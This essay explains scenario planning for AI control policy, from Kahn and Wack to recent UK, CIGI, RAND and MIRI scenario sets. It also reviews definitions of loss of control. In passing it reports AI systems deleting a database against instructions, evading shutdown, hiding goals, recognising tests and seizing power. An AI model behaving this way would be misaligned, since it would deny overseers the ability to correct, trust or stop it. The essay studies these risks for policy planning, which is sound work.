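# Scenario Planning for AI Control: Choosing Assumptions and Stress-Testing Policy

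## Scenario exercises and the question of human control

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions when the future is too uncertain to predict. Planners write several internally consistent accounts of how events might go and check how a policy would fare in each. Military analysts in the United States developed the method in the 1950s, the oil company Shell adopted it around 1970, and governments now use it for subjects ranging from ageing to climate policy. In the 2020s, governments, think tanks and research groups began writing scenarios about advanced artificial intelligence. In each scenario, people either keep or lose control of the most capable systems, and the value of many AI policies depends on which happens.

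Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. It differs from control, because a misaligned system is still under control if its operators can notice the fault and correct it or switch the system off. The *control outcome* of a scenario is whether humans can still direct, correct and stop the most capable AI systems. The *control assumption* is what the exercise's designers decide in advance about that outcome. Control can also fail partly or in stages, but a yes-or-no outcome is enough to show how the method works.

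### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast describes what its author thinks is most likely to happen, often as a number with a margin around it. Most forecasting models project historical trends forward, according to the UK Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a handbook for officials. The modeller can vary an assumption such as economic growth to get high, middle and low results. All three assume that the system works in the same way, and the model becomes unreliable when the system changes.

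In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that US output would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%. Pierre Wack (1985) cited this example in *Scenarios*, the first of two articles on his years as a planner at Shell. He argued that forecasts are often right, because tomorrow often resembles today, so managers come to trust them and have no alternative when conditions change.

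A scenario writer does not claim that the events described are the most likely ones. A prediction of a single event is either right or wrong, but DeWeerd (1967), in *Political-Military Scenarios*, pointed out that one weak element does not ruin a well-built scenario, since the reader wants to know how a plan copes with a situation of that kind. However, scenarios cannot be scored as forecasts can, and a writer who favours a policy can invent a future in which it does well. DeWeerd had seen this done for weapons systems and thought it the most dangerous use of the method.

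The case for scenarios is strongest under what planners call deep uncertainty, where people don't know the odds and may not know all the possible outcomes. A fire insurer, by contrast, knows what can happen and can estimate the odds from past fires. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) treats AI as a case of deep uncertainty and says that more data or better calculation cannot resolve such uncertainty. That is too strong as a general rule, since evidence sometimes turns an uncertainty into an ordinary risk, but it is more reasonable where there are no past cases to count.

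Planners usually start a set of scenarios by listing drivers, the trends that could shape the policy area. They sort the drivers by how much they matter and how certain their course is. An important driver whose course is settled is a *predetermined element* and belongs in every scenario, while an important driver that could go either way is a *critical uncertainty*. Planners turn each critical uncertainty into an *axis*, a line between two extreme but plausible outcomes. The security axis in *AI Scenarios 2030*, for example, runs from AI systems that often evade human control to systems that remain within it. Crossing two axes gives four scenarios. Crossing five gives thirty-two, so planners then have to remove combinations of outcomes that could not occur together and choose among the rest.

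Once planners have a set of scenarios, they can run a *policy stress test*, also known as wind-tunnelling, in which they check one policy against every scenario and note where it fails. For example, a law might require AI companies to report serious incidents within a week. The reports help regulators and engineers repair faults in scenarios where control holds, but if control fails quickly, the first serious report may arrive too late for anyone to act on it, which is a reason to want a faster measure. A policy that does acceptably well in every scenario is *robust*, even if it isn't the best choice in any of them.

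### Kahn at RAND

People stress-tested plans before the practice had that name. In the 1950s the physicist Herman Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that advised the US Air Force, on weapons that would enter service five to fifteen years later. *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957) used the B-36 bomber to show what could go wrong. Its designers, working during the Second World War, expected it to carry conventional explosives to Germany or Japan past propeller-driven fighters. None of their analyses allowed for atomic bombs, a Soviet enemy, jet fighters or guided missiles. Any one of these changes could have made the plane worthless or vastly more valuable.

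Kahn and Mann proposed designing for many circumstances at once, which they called contingency planning. In their invented example, a planner must divide $150 million between long-range air defences, local air defences and shelters without knowing whether the enemy will attack with a small, medium or large force. They calculated the best division for each size of attack, then how well each plan would do against the other two. The figures below are the fraction that survives.

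| Plan | Small attack | Medium attack | Large attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for a small attack | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Best for a medium attack | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Best for a large attack | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Compromise | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

A planner who prepares for a small attack and meets a large one could have done 67% better. Later writers call this shortfall against the best available plan *regret*. Kahn and Mann thought an analyst's main job was to find a fourth plan, so that the planner need not agonise over which of the first three rows to pick. Their compromise puts $90 million into shelters and $30 million into each kind of air defence. The specialised plans beat it by only 5%, 4% and 12%.

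They then considered what would happen if the enemy developed a missile that a plane could launch from beyond the reach of the local defences. The money spent on those defences would be wasted, and survival in the small attack would drop from about two-thirds to under half. The compromise was robust against the three attacks in the set, but not against a weapon its designers had left out. An AI policy that passes its tests only in futures where humans keep control is open to the same objection.

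Kahn and Mann wrote of contingencies. The word "scenario" came from film and radio, and DeWeerd, who also worked at RAND, recalled his surprise when he first heard a general apply it to a military event, in 1944. Kahn later co-founded the Hudson Institute, another research organisation, and made the word familiar. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation, and says it is not a predictive device. One use it lists is supplying artificial "case histories" where real ones are scarce. Real cases were scarce for nuclear war, and they are scarce for loss of control over advanced AI. An invented case can show how one event might lead to another, but not how often such things happen.

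Plausibility is also an unreliable test for choosing scenarios. DeWeerd retold a story from the memoirs of General Matthew Ridgway, who in 1940 wrote a war game that opened with a surprise Japanese air attack on the US fleet at Pearl Harbor. His fellow officers thought it too improbable to be worth playing. The attack came the next year. The story is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody collects the rejected scenarios that never happened, but it does show that a group of experienced people can mistake an unfamiliar scenario for an impossible one.

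### Wack at Shell

Shell brought the method into business. Its earlier planning system looked six years ahead and in effect assumed that existing trends would continue. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), a Shell manager named Davidson brought Wack in from the company's French arm to win the attention of senior executives, and Wack and his colleague Edward Newland then defined the practice together.

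Wack's first attempt, in France, did not help much. He combined the possible answers to two open questions, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the French government would liberalise its oil market, to get four scenarios. These led to obvious, conflicting strategies, with no basis for choosing among them. Shell's top managers also found little use in the first set he helped write for the whole group. They handled uncertainty every day when they decided where to drill, but they could use geology to reason about those decisions, while the scenarios gave them only the uncertainties.

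Wack's team had not separated what was predetermined from what was uncertain. He used the Ganges to illustrate what he meant by predetermined. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper basin, people can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh, at the foot of the Himalayas, within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that.

The team looked for future developments in the oil market that past events had already made nearly certain. It studied each producing country and asked what that country would want. Those with ample reserves could not usefully spend much more money, and those that could spend it lacked the reserves, so none had both the means and the motive to pump as much oil as the consuming countries' forecasts required. A tight market and a sharp price rise were therefore nearly certain, but the date and governments' responses were not.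 The scenarios of September 1972 put the disruption in 1975, about two years later than it actually came, in the autumn of 1973.

The team also wrote a scenario in which nothing disruptive happened, and listed the conditions it required. Explorers would have to find large new reserves in every oil region at once, producers would have to willingly drain their fields for money they could not use, and no war or accident could create a need for spare capacity. Shell's planners called it the "three-miracles" scenario. They used it to show managers how much they had to believe in order to go on as before.

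Wack was describing his own team's work, and later retellings have exaggerated its influence. By his own account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 presentations. His distinction between predetermined elements and critical uncertainties does not depend on how much Shell benefited from it, and it also applies to AI. *AI Scenarios 2030* treats further progress as close to predetermined, and even the lowest score on its capability axis means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The critical uncertainty is whether those systems remain controllable.

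### Why control is an unusual planning variable

One way human control of AI differs from most critical uncertainties planners face is how little the people who study it agree. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, reviewed the record of experts and forecasters on AI risk. In a large survey, AI researchers' answers to many questions varied so much that only a few of them could be near the truth, and the answers changed with the wording. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction, debated existential risks for months with an incentive to persuade one another. The two groups' estimates on AI did not converge. These results predate today's systems, and the tournament's central dispute was over extinction, which is narrower than loss of control. Still, the groups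 had already shared their evidence and arguments at length, so more debate would probably not have brought them to agree.

They had no past case to settle it, either. Forecasters normally start from a base rate, such as the share of similar rivers that flood in a given year. Nobody has a base rate for how often civilisations keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Incidents with present systems provide some evidence, but the experts also dispute how far it applies to much more capable systems.

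Whether humans keep control of AI can determine whether a policy helps or harms, so the policy that ranks first in one scenario may rank last in another. Most variables change only the size of a policy's benefit. A new railway, for example, is worth more if the economy grows fast than if it grows slowly, and a rough guess about growth is often good enough for planning. But suppose a government can spend public money to bring AGI forward by five years. If control holds, the money was well spent, because new medicines and higher incomes arrive five years early. If control fails, the spending has brought the failure closer and removed five years in which researchers might have learned to prevent it.

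Convergence Analysis makes the point with a grid that crosses the arrival date of AGI with the difficulty of alignment. An analyst who examines each variable separately might conclude that later arrival is safer and easier alignment is better, but would miss that if alignment is easy, AGI in five years may be better than AGI in twenty. Alignment difficulty does not settle the preference alone, though. A government that expects a more reckless rival to build AGI first might want speed even if it fears for control, and whether that argument is sound depends on how likely the rival is to fail.

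Policy can change the control outcome, unlike the monsoon in Wack's example. Convergence Analysis notes that a variable fixed for one actor may be one that another can change. A state that is home to the leading AI companies can pass laws that make loss of control less likely, while a small country without such companies may largely have to accept the outcome, so the two would need different exercises.

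Planners still have to judge which scenarios are more likely. As Convergence Analysis concedes, an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but most strategies will work in some and fail in others. Planners can use the scenarios to see which decisions depend on that judgement and which would be the same either way.

### Who runs these exercises, and in what order

The UK's Government Office for Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* with the AI Security Institute and the science ministry so that government departments could test their policies against the same scenarios. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, co-hosted a day of scenario work on AI and national security in Ottawa in March 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. RAND still produces scenarios,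 and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used RAND's *Emerging Technology Beyond 2035* as a model for its own AI scenarios. The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of the coming years with two endings.

It is sensible for planners to begin an exercise on AI control by defining what counts as control, since people who mean different things by the word will appear to disagree about the facts. They then choose the control assumption, which is whether control holds in every scenario, fails in every scenario, or varies between scenarios. If it varies, they can compare the scenarios in which control holds with those in which it fails, and test policies in both. If a policy does well in one kind and badly in the other, they have to weigh the results without agreed probabilities. After that they watch for *signposts*, observable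 events that make one scenario more likely than another, and revise the policy when the signposts change.

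## Stating what "under control" means in a scenario

Planners cannot test a policy against the assumption that humans stay in control of AI without defining "control", because people disagree about what counts as losing it. In 2025 a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, wiped a live database after its user had told it to change nothing. The user had failed to direct the system but could still stop it. Some planners would call that a loss of control, others a software fault. If both groups test a law on emergency shutdowns, they may reach opposite results even though they agree on every fact.

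### Definitions in use

The same case can count as loss of control under one published definition and not under another. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this includes the deleted database. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that governments set up, defined loss of control much more narrowly, as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control" with no clear path to regaining it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the two definitions. They think the EU's drafters did not mean to include small accidents, since the code classes loss of control as a risk with significant effects on the European market. They are probably right, but a planner who copies only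 the definition into a scenario omits that context.

Even the stricter wording is unclear about recovery, because "no clear path" could mean that regaining control is impossible or only that it is slow and expensive. In one published scenario that Stix and colleagues discuss, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, which severely slows hospitals and ports. People eventually take the affected systems offline despite the AI's resistance. A plan for running hospitals without computers for some weeks would be valuable in that scenario, but much less valuable if people never regained control.

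Participants in an exercise may also bring meanings of "control" from their own fields. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path. In cybersecurity, it can mean unauthorised access to personal data.

Stix and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no question with three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily.
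- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* causes the greatest possible damage, permanently. Human extinction is the main example.

They rate an event by its severity (how many people it harms and how badly) and its persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). Persistence depends on more than whether the AI system can be stopped. If the system has released a pathogen, its operators can switch it off and still face an epidemic.

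To set the boundaries, Stix and colleagues read 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 gave enough detail to estimate the economic damage. The lower boundary is $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted sum at which US officials in 2011 counted a cyberattack on data as a national event. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell between the boundaries, and four ended in human extinction. Because none fell below $1.4 billion, Stix and colleagues infer that the term does not cover smaller events. But people who write about AI risk tend to write about disasters, so the finding may only show which events those writers thought worth describing.

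The three degrees help a planner state how bad a failure is, but not who controls what. Stix and her colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show a severe failure that ends in a day or a minor one that lasts forever. They also left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain for their method. Yet people could survive for centuries under an AI system that nobody could correct. That would be a permanent loss of control without extinction and perhaps without much economic damage.

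CIGI describes two extremes instead. With high controllability, users can reliably make AI systems work as they intend, and with low controllability they cannot. Its table also lists reasons for each extreme that a scenario writer could use. Under high controllability, researchers have learned to detect hidden goals, and operators can identify, contain and switch off uncontrollable systems. Under low controllability, control methods remain unreliable and more capable systems deceive people more skilfully. The high extreme still includes misuse and harm from many AI systems interacting, so a planner does not have to treat a controlled world as safe. The definition's weak point is the word "users", which covers a hospital, a criminal gang and a dictator alike.

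### One score for several things

The Government Office for Science scores control from 1 to 5 on its Security axis. At the low end, AI systems "often act unintendedly, evade human control" and reason in ways that nobody can fully explain. At the high end, they "act as intended, remain within human control" and people can understand their reasoning. Malfunctions and malicious use are severe and widespread at the low end but rarer and milder at the high end. The axis therefore combines alignment, control, interpretability (how well people can understand a system's inner workings) and malicious use.

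"Under control" can refer to whether AI systems do what their users want, how easily people can stop them, how well people understand their reasoning, and how little criminals use them. These can move in opposite directions. Suppose a planner scores each from 1 to 5 and averages the scores. In one world, AI systems do what their users want and are easy to stop (5 and 5), but nobody understands their reasoning and criminals use them widely (1 and 1). In another, AI systems pursue their own aims and evade shutdown (1 and 1), but people can follow their reasoning and criminals rarely use them (5 and 5). Both worlds score 3, but checking customers' identities would help against the criminals in the first and do almost nothing about the systems that evade shutdown in the second.

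The contents of the axis have also changed. In the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), first developed by its staff in 2023, the axis was called "Safety" and included whether AI controlled critical systems such as power plants. Malicious use came under a different axis, which covered how widely people use AI. In the 2026 edition, the axis is called "Security" and includes malicious use, while how much autonomy people give AI comes under Adoption. A 4 in one edition therefore does not mean the same as a 4 in the other. The office says the new name is a clearer description, and it does suit cyberattacks and fraud, but readers may not realise that "Security" also includes AI systems with goals of their own.

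A combined axis keeps the number of scenarios manageable. Four separate yes-or-no axes would produce 16 combinations before the planner had considered capability or adoption, and few officials will read 16 scenarios. The written accounts in the UK set do distinguish misuse from disobedience, so confusion is most likely among people who work from the scores. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers malicious use, loss of control and risks to human autonomy in separate sections. A planner can do the same in the text of each scenario, even after using a single axis to select it.

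### Six questions to answer in writing

Most of these problems go away if the planner answers six questions for each scenario.

| Question | Answers that would change the test |
|---|---|
| Which AI systems? | The few most capable; every system in wide use; copies that anyone can download |
| Who controls them? | The developer; each customer; a government; one faction within a government |
| Over which decisions? | Drafting documents; running a power grid; ordering an attack; training the next AI system |
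| For how long? | Until 2030; until AI becomes much more capable; permanently |
| Could people regain control after losing it? | Within hours; after months without computer networks; never |
| Who knows the true position? | The operators; regulators; the public; nobody in the scenario |

The range of decisions a system can make largely determines how much damage a failure can do. In 2023 the UK government wrote that for AI to pose an existential threat, AI systems would have to outpace the measures against them, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. A chatbot that ignores its instructions but cannot reach a power grid or a weapon does not meet all of those conditions. Stix and colleagues distinguish what a system could do with the tools around it from what its operators have authorised. A scenario should state both, since a disobedient system may ignore the limits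 of its authorisation.

Because a scenario has a final date, planners can easily forget that control may not last much beyond it. In Augmented Growth, a scenario by the Government Office for Science, AI systems generally act as intended in 2030. In the scenario's outlook to 2040, dangerous systems could still spread because safety measures are hard to enforce worldwide. If a policy takes ten years to work, planners need an assumption about control that covers the whole period.

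### Four hard cases

In CIGI's Hyperpower scenario, one company or government has a superintelligence that does exactly what its leader orders. The leader uses it to hold back rivals and may permanently impose one set of values on later generations. Humans can still direct, correct and stop the AI, so it is under control, but a single faction holds that control and nobody else can take it back. Labelling this future uncontrolled because it is terrible would mislead a planner who was testing a research programme to make AI more obedient, since the programme would appear to help when it would really strengthen the tyrant. Dividing authority over the system might help. CIGI suggests placing the system under an organisation that includes rival military powers, each able to threaten retaliation if another tried to seize it.

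*Gradual disempowerment*, in which humans lose influence step by step as they hand decisions to AI, without any system rebelling, is harder to classify. CIGI takes the idea from a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues. A company might let AI choose its suppliers because the AI is faster, and competitors would follow to avoid losing business. Governments would automate their decisions for fear of falling behind other countries. Each AI system does what its user wants, but people eventually matter little as workers or decision-makers. In the Government Office for Science's Transformation Economy scenario, which scores 4 out of 5 for Security, people still approve high-level decisions but overrule AI less and less.

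CIGI counts this as a kind of loss of control, whereas Bengio and colleagues put risks to human autonomy in a different category. The label matters less if the scenario states who could still reverse course. Any one company could switch off its own AI but would lose customers to competitors, so people keep effective control only if companies or countries can act together. An emergency off-switch would therefore add little, while an international limit on automated decisions might work. People who freely delegate decisions and like the results have arguably lost nothing as long as they could take the decisions back without unacceptable losses, so the scenario should give a date after which they could not.

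Because alignment and control are separate, a disobedient system on isolated computers still counts as controlled if engineers can switch it off. It would score lower for alignment on the UK axis, but CIGI's table lists the ability to contain and switch off such a system as a feature of high controllability. The planner still has to state how long containment would last as AI improves. CIGI compares containment at first to children keeping adults locked in a room, and later to ants trying to stop a corporation from building a power plant. Containment also protects people only from the systems of developers who practise it. In CIGI's scenario of a rogue superintelligence, some cautious companies keep their systems contained and then lose the race to reckless competitors.

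The last case is a system that only appears obedient. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", from the earlier set by the Government Office for Science, a company releases what seems to be AGI. It passes the agreed checks, but evaluators cannot tell whether it is behaving normally or has recognised that they are testing it. The office gave this scenario 4 out of 5 for safety. For the 2026 edition, it reworked the scenario into Take-Off, in which the leading system definitely has hidden goals, and lowered the score to 1. People in the two scenarios might see much the same evidence, because in Take-Off the incidents look isolated and the repairs seem to work. Testers already face a mild form of this problem. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use.

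The writer of a control scenario should state both what the AI system would do if its operators tried to stop it and what they believe it would do. For example, a law requiring companies to shut down any AI system that disobeys would take effect too late if the system hid its disobedience until it could resist a shutdown. The writer should also decide when control failed, which may be long before anyone in the story notices. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because that moment can be difficult to identify.

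### A vague assumption rewritten

"In 2032, AI is highly capable and humans remain in control" answers almost none of the six questions. A usable version might read:

> Until the end of 2032, the five companies that train the most capable AI systems can correct or shut down every copy within an hour, and national regulators can order them to do so. Nobody can recall the less capable models that the public has already downloaded. AI systems give advice on military force, electricity supply and the training of new AI, but people make the decisions and often reject the advice. If a company lost control of a system, it could regain it within a month by closing its data centres. The systems would in fact obey a shutdown order. Their developers believe this but cannot prove it, and the public is unsure.

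The law that requires AI companies to report serious incidents within a week works for ordinary faults. If a system escapes and recovery takes a month, a week is a long delay, so a planner might shorten the deadline for escapes. The law does not cover the downloaded models, because no company is running them to file a report.

Now suppose the planner changes one fact, so that the systems would resist a shutdown order but their developers still believe they would obey. The companies would have no incident to report until someone tried to shut a system down. This is a reason for the law to require regular shutdown drills, though a system that could recognise a drill might comply with it and still resist a real order.

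## Deciding whether control holds, fails or varies

After defining control for one scenario, a planner still has to decide how to treat it across the whole set. The planner can assume that humans keep control in every scenario, assume that they lose it unless someone prevents that, let the outcome vary between scenarios, or leave the subject out. Published exercises have done all four, and the choice can determine which policies look good before anyone has tested them.

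### Assuming that control holds

Economists who project the effects of AGI often assume that people stay in control of it, sometimes without saying so. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) modelled what happens to output and wages as machines take over human work. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to perform each one. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially over time. If the complexity of human work has an upper limit, machines can eventually do all of it; otherwise, some tasks always remain for people.

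*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) summarises the four scenarios that result. With business as usual, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep pace. If machines can do all work within 20 years, wages rise for a while and then collapse, while growth climbs to 18% a year. If machines can do all work within five years, wages start to collapse in the third year. In the last scenario, a burst of automation drives wages down, but machines still cannot do some tasks, and wages recover once enough capital has built up to make labour scarce again.

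The model treats AI systems and robots as capital that a household owns and collects income from, so it assumes that people control them. Korinek's remedy for collapsing wages, which is to give a small part of the fast-growing output to the workers who have lost out, depends on the same assumption. If AI systems directed their own output, the household might receive nothing and the government might have nothing to tax. Korinek and Suh mention existential risk when they survey earlier research, but none of their four scenarios includes it. Korinek also lists alignment among the jobs that people might keep, because only people can ultimately judge whether AI is behaving as they wish, but that job exists only if the AI accepts correction.

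The assumption that control holds is reasonable for many questions. A ministry choosing between wage subsidies and retraining needs to know how far and how fast wages might fall. A scenario in which AI has killed everyone can't help it choose, because neither scheme would be worth anything.

This defence fails when the policy itself might affect control. Korinek and Suh calculate that a government could keep wages growing by slowing automation, but the lost output, small at first, would eventually approach everything the economy could have produced. If slower automation also gave researchers time to learn how to control AI, the calculation would omit that benefit. Sytsma's RAND study comparing assistive with autonomous AI, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), has the same gap. Sytsma therefore calculates how large the missing benefits would have to be, so that readers can judge whether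 they are that large. To justify giving up autonomous AI until 2045, safety and other benefits outside the model would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP.

In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (2025), Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas included a failure of control among their scenarios but set it aside. They charted US output per person since 1870 and extended it to 2050 under several scenarios. One continues the historical growth of about 1.9% a year. In another, output rises steeply as machines learn to produce everything people need. In a third, malevolent machines drive humanity extinct and GDP falls to zero, as Thornhill noted in *Who's right about AI*. Wynne and Derr preferred a fourth, in which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years, making each American only a few thousand dollars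 richer by 2050. The 0.3-point figure is the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range that runs up to 3 points.

They gave the two extreme lines little weight because they saw little empirical evidence for either. Readers can at least see what they set aside, which is harder with Korinek and Suh's model. But a lack of evidence is a weak reason to dismiss an event that has never happened, since 150 years of growth figures could hardly show signs of it. The chart also shows no outcome between ordinary growth and extinction, such as a rich economy that people no longer direct.

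### Assuming that control fails by default

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit founded in 2000, start from the opposite premise. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and they think it would probably end in human extinction. Their four scenarios differ in how governments respond:

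- *Off Switch and Halt*: countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. At some point they use them, and they resume only when researchers can justify confidence that it is safe, perhaps decades later.
- *US National Project*: the American government races to build advanced AI and to take control of its development worldwide.
- *Light-Touch*: private companies carry on with little government intervention, much as they did in 2025.
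- *Threat of Sabotage*: development slows because countries threaten to sabotage any rival project that gets too far ahead.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as low under a halt, medium under the threat of sabotage, and high in the other two scenarios. They also rate the risks of misuse, war and the world getting stuck with a harmful regime. For the national project, for example, they rate the risk of misuse as low because few people have access to the AI, but they rate the other three risks as high.

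Scenarios of this kind are useful for working out what prevention would require. Barnett and Scher attach about 400 research questions to theirs, and some point to conditions that are easy to miss. For example, the threat of sabotage works only if AI projects are secure enough to keep out terrorists but vulnerable enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere.

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, though, and the ranking follows largely from the premise. None of the scenarios has alignment prove easy. In that future, a halt would delay AI's benefits for decades without making anyone safer. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits among the halt's drawbacks, but they don't weigh that loss in a future where the halt was unnecessary. They argue that even sceptics should want an off switch, because the power to monitor and restrict AI would also help against terrorism and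 international instability. That argument is good, but it supports building the switch much more strongly than using it.

### The Ottawa workshop

CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office let control vary across the scenarios in their Ottawa workshop of 26 March 2025. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and representatives of AI companies. The organisers sent them a background paper with the scenarios in advance.

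CIGI built its scenarios from three variables. The first was how capable AI would be in 2030, with five possible paths: a stall, a plateau below AGI, fast progress that had not yet reached AGI, AGI, and superintelligence. The second was controllability, either high or low. The third was the number of leading developers: many (ten or more companies, say), two (perhaps one in the United States and one in China) or one with an unassailable lead. These variables give 30 combinations, which CIGI cut to five scenarios.

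| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Controllability | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 | High | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Much better, but below AGI | Mostly high | Gradual disempowerment |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences | High | War fought at machine speed |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence | High | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences | Low | Human extinction |

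CIGI wanted scenarios that raised new or neglected questions for national security, so it favoured the extreme ones. It treated the plateau much like fast progress, because people living through a plateau could not rule out an imminent breakthrough. It skipped AGI and went straight to superintelligence, reasoning that anyone with one human-level system could run many copies at high speed and would soon have something far more capable. It kept only the controllable versions of the stall and fast progress. Less capable systems are probably easier to control, and people adopt reliable systems more widely, which makes misuse and over-dependence bigger problems.

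CIGI thought it highly unlikely that humans could control superintelligence, at least if it arrived soon, yet two of its five scenarios assume that they can. It kept them because some companies and policymakers are aiming or hoping for controllable superintelligence, so somebody should examine what would follow if they got it. This reasoning is sound because supporters of such a project can be expected to disagree with critics about how likely it is to fail. If the project would lead to war or tyranny even when it worked, optimism about alignment would not answer that objection. CIGI also kept the stall scenario, despite calling its assumption highly unrealistic, to show how much the spread of existing AI would change by itself.

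The selection also left a gap. Of the 30 combinations, 15 have low controllability, and CIGI dropped the 12 of those in which AI falls short of superintelligence. Precarious Precipice partly fills this gap, because it allows for serious accidents and for loss of control over some AI agents. But officials have no full scenario to help them prepare for a moderately capable system that escapes and that people recapture at great cost, which Stix and colleagues would call a bounded loss of control. One of the five scenarios ends with a rogue superintelligence because CIGI chose to write one, so the 20% share is not an estimate of the risk.

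### RAND's eight scenarios

Control can also vary across scenarios without being one of the variables used to generate them. In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) crossed two patterns of AGI development (several actors racing closely, or a single actor leading) with four geopolitical outcomes: AGI empowers the United States, empowers its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. They looked for the most consequential futures rather than the most likely ones, and revised their drafts after testing them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers.

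The team's descriptions show what it assumed about control in each scenario:

| Scenario | Development | Geopolitical result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors | Favours the US | Holds, because developers make AGI reliable |
| Cold War 2 | Several actors | Favours adversaries | Mostly holds, but rivalry leaves little room for cooperation on safety |
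| The Wild Frontier | Several actors | Weakens both | Fails in places, as some systems malfunction dangerously |
| The Corked Bottle | Several actors | Development halts | Open: a treaty slows AI after a serious accident |
| The New '90s | One actor | Favours the US | Holds, and success in alignment helps explain the American lead |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One actor | Favours China | Holds, since AGI is loyal to the regime |
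| The AGI Coup | One actor | Weakens both | Fails, as AGIs take power and nobody can switch them off |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One actor | Development halts | Hardly arises, because the danger is war over who gets AGI first |

The control outcome therefore changes along with who develops AGI and who gains from it. In the AGI Coup, the only scenario with an outright takeover, several companies race one another and neglect safeguards. That could happen at least as easily with more developers, so the scenario's place in the half of the table where one actor leads doesn't show that concentrating development makes a takeover more likely.

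Pavel and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of alignment underlies all eight scenarios, which is a good reason to have given it its own axis. That would have doubled the set to 16 scenarios, some of which would make little sense, since control over AGI hardly matters if nobody completes it. Their one takeover scenario also leaves out how the AGIs would seize power, so a government could use it as a reminder that a takeover might happen, but not to test whether isolating its military networks would help.

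### Leaving control out

In 2026, Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight organisation, produced four scenarios in *Foresight on AI*. They cover AI in every public and private space, AI companions that manage people's relationships, unreliable AI that institutions have adopted too quickly, and upheaval at work. None of them varies how much control people have over AI or tests what happens if they lose it.

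Much goes wrong in these futures, but people ultimately keep control of the unreliable systems. When a family asks an AI assistant for a pizza coupon, it trades their biometric data for one, and a faulty update shuts down more than a million robots. Yet in the scenario where the public feels most powerless, an insurance company settles a class action, stops using its discriminatory algorithm and refunds its customers. In the scenario about companions, people let AI decide whom they see and what they believe. This could be an early stage of gradual disempowerment, but Policy Horizons Canada does not ask whether society could reverse it.

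Leaving control out of the scenarios has much the same effect as assuming that it holds, except that readers may not notice the assumption. A department responsible for privacy or employment may have good reason to leave it out, since it has enough to do without superintelligence and a vivid catastrophe could take over the discussion. A single sentence would make the assumption clear: "In all four scenarios people can still correct AI systems or switch them off, and we have not considered what happens if they can't."

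Scenarios about "control" of AI can cover who controls it but omit the possibility that people lose control. In *AI and Geopolitics*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) asked who could control the development of AI, and described four futures, led respectively by American companies, the US government, China and an international consortium. They warned separately that AI might become an actor with motives of its own, but none of the four futures includes this.

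### Working back from the plan

*Assumption-based planning*, which James Dewar and three colleagues published at RAND in 1993, offers a way to decide when an uncontrolled scenario is worth including. The method starts from a plan, whereas scenario planners usually start by asking what might happen in the world. The planner lists the plan's assumptions, asks which of them could fail and what would go wrong if they did, and chooses signposts that would give warning.

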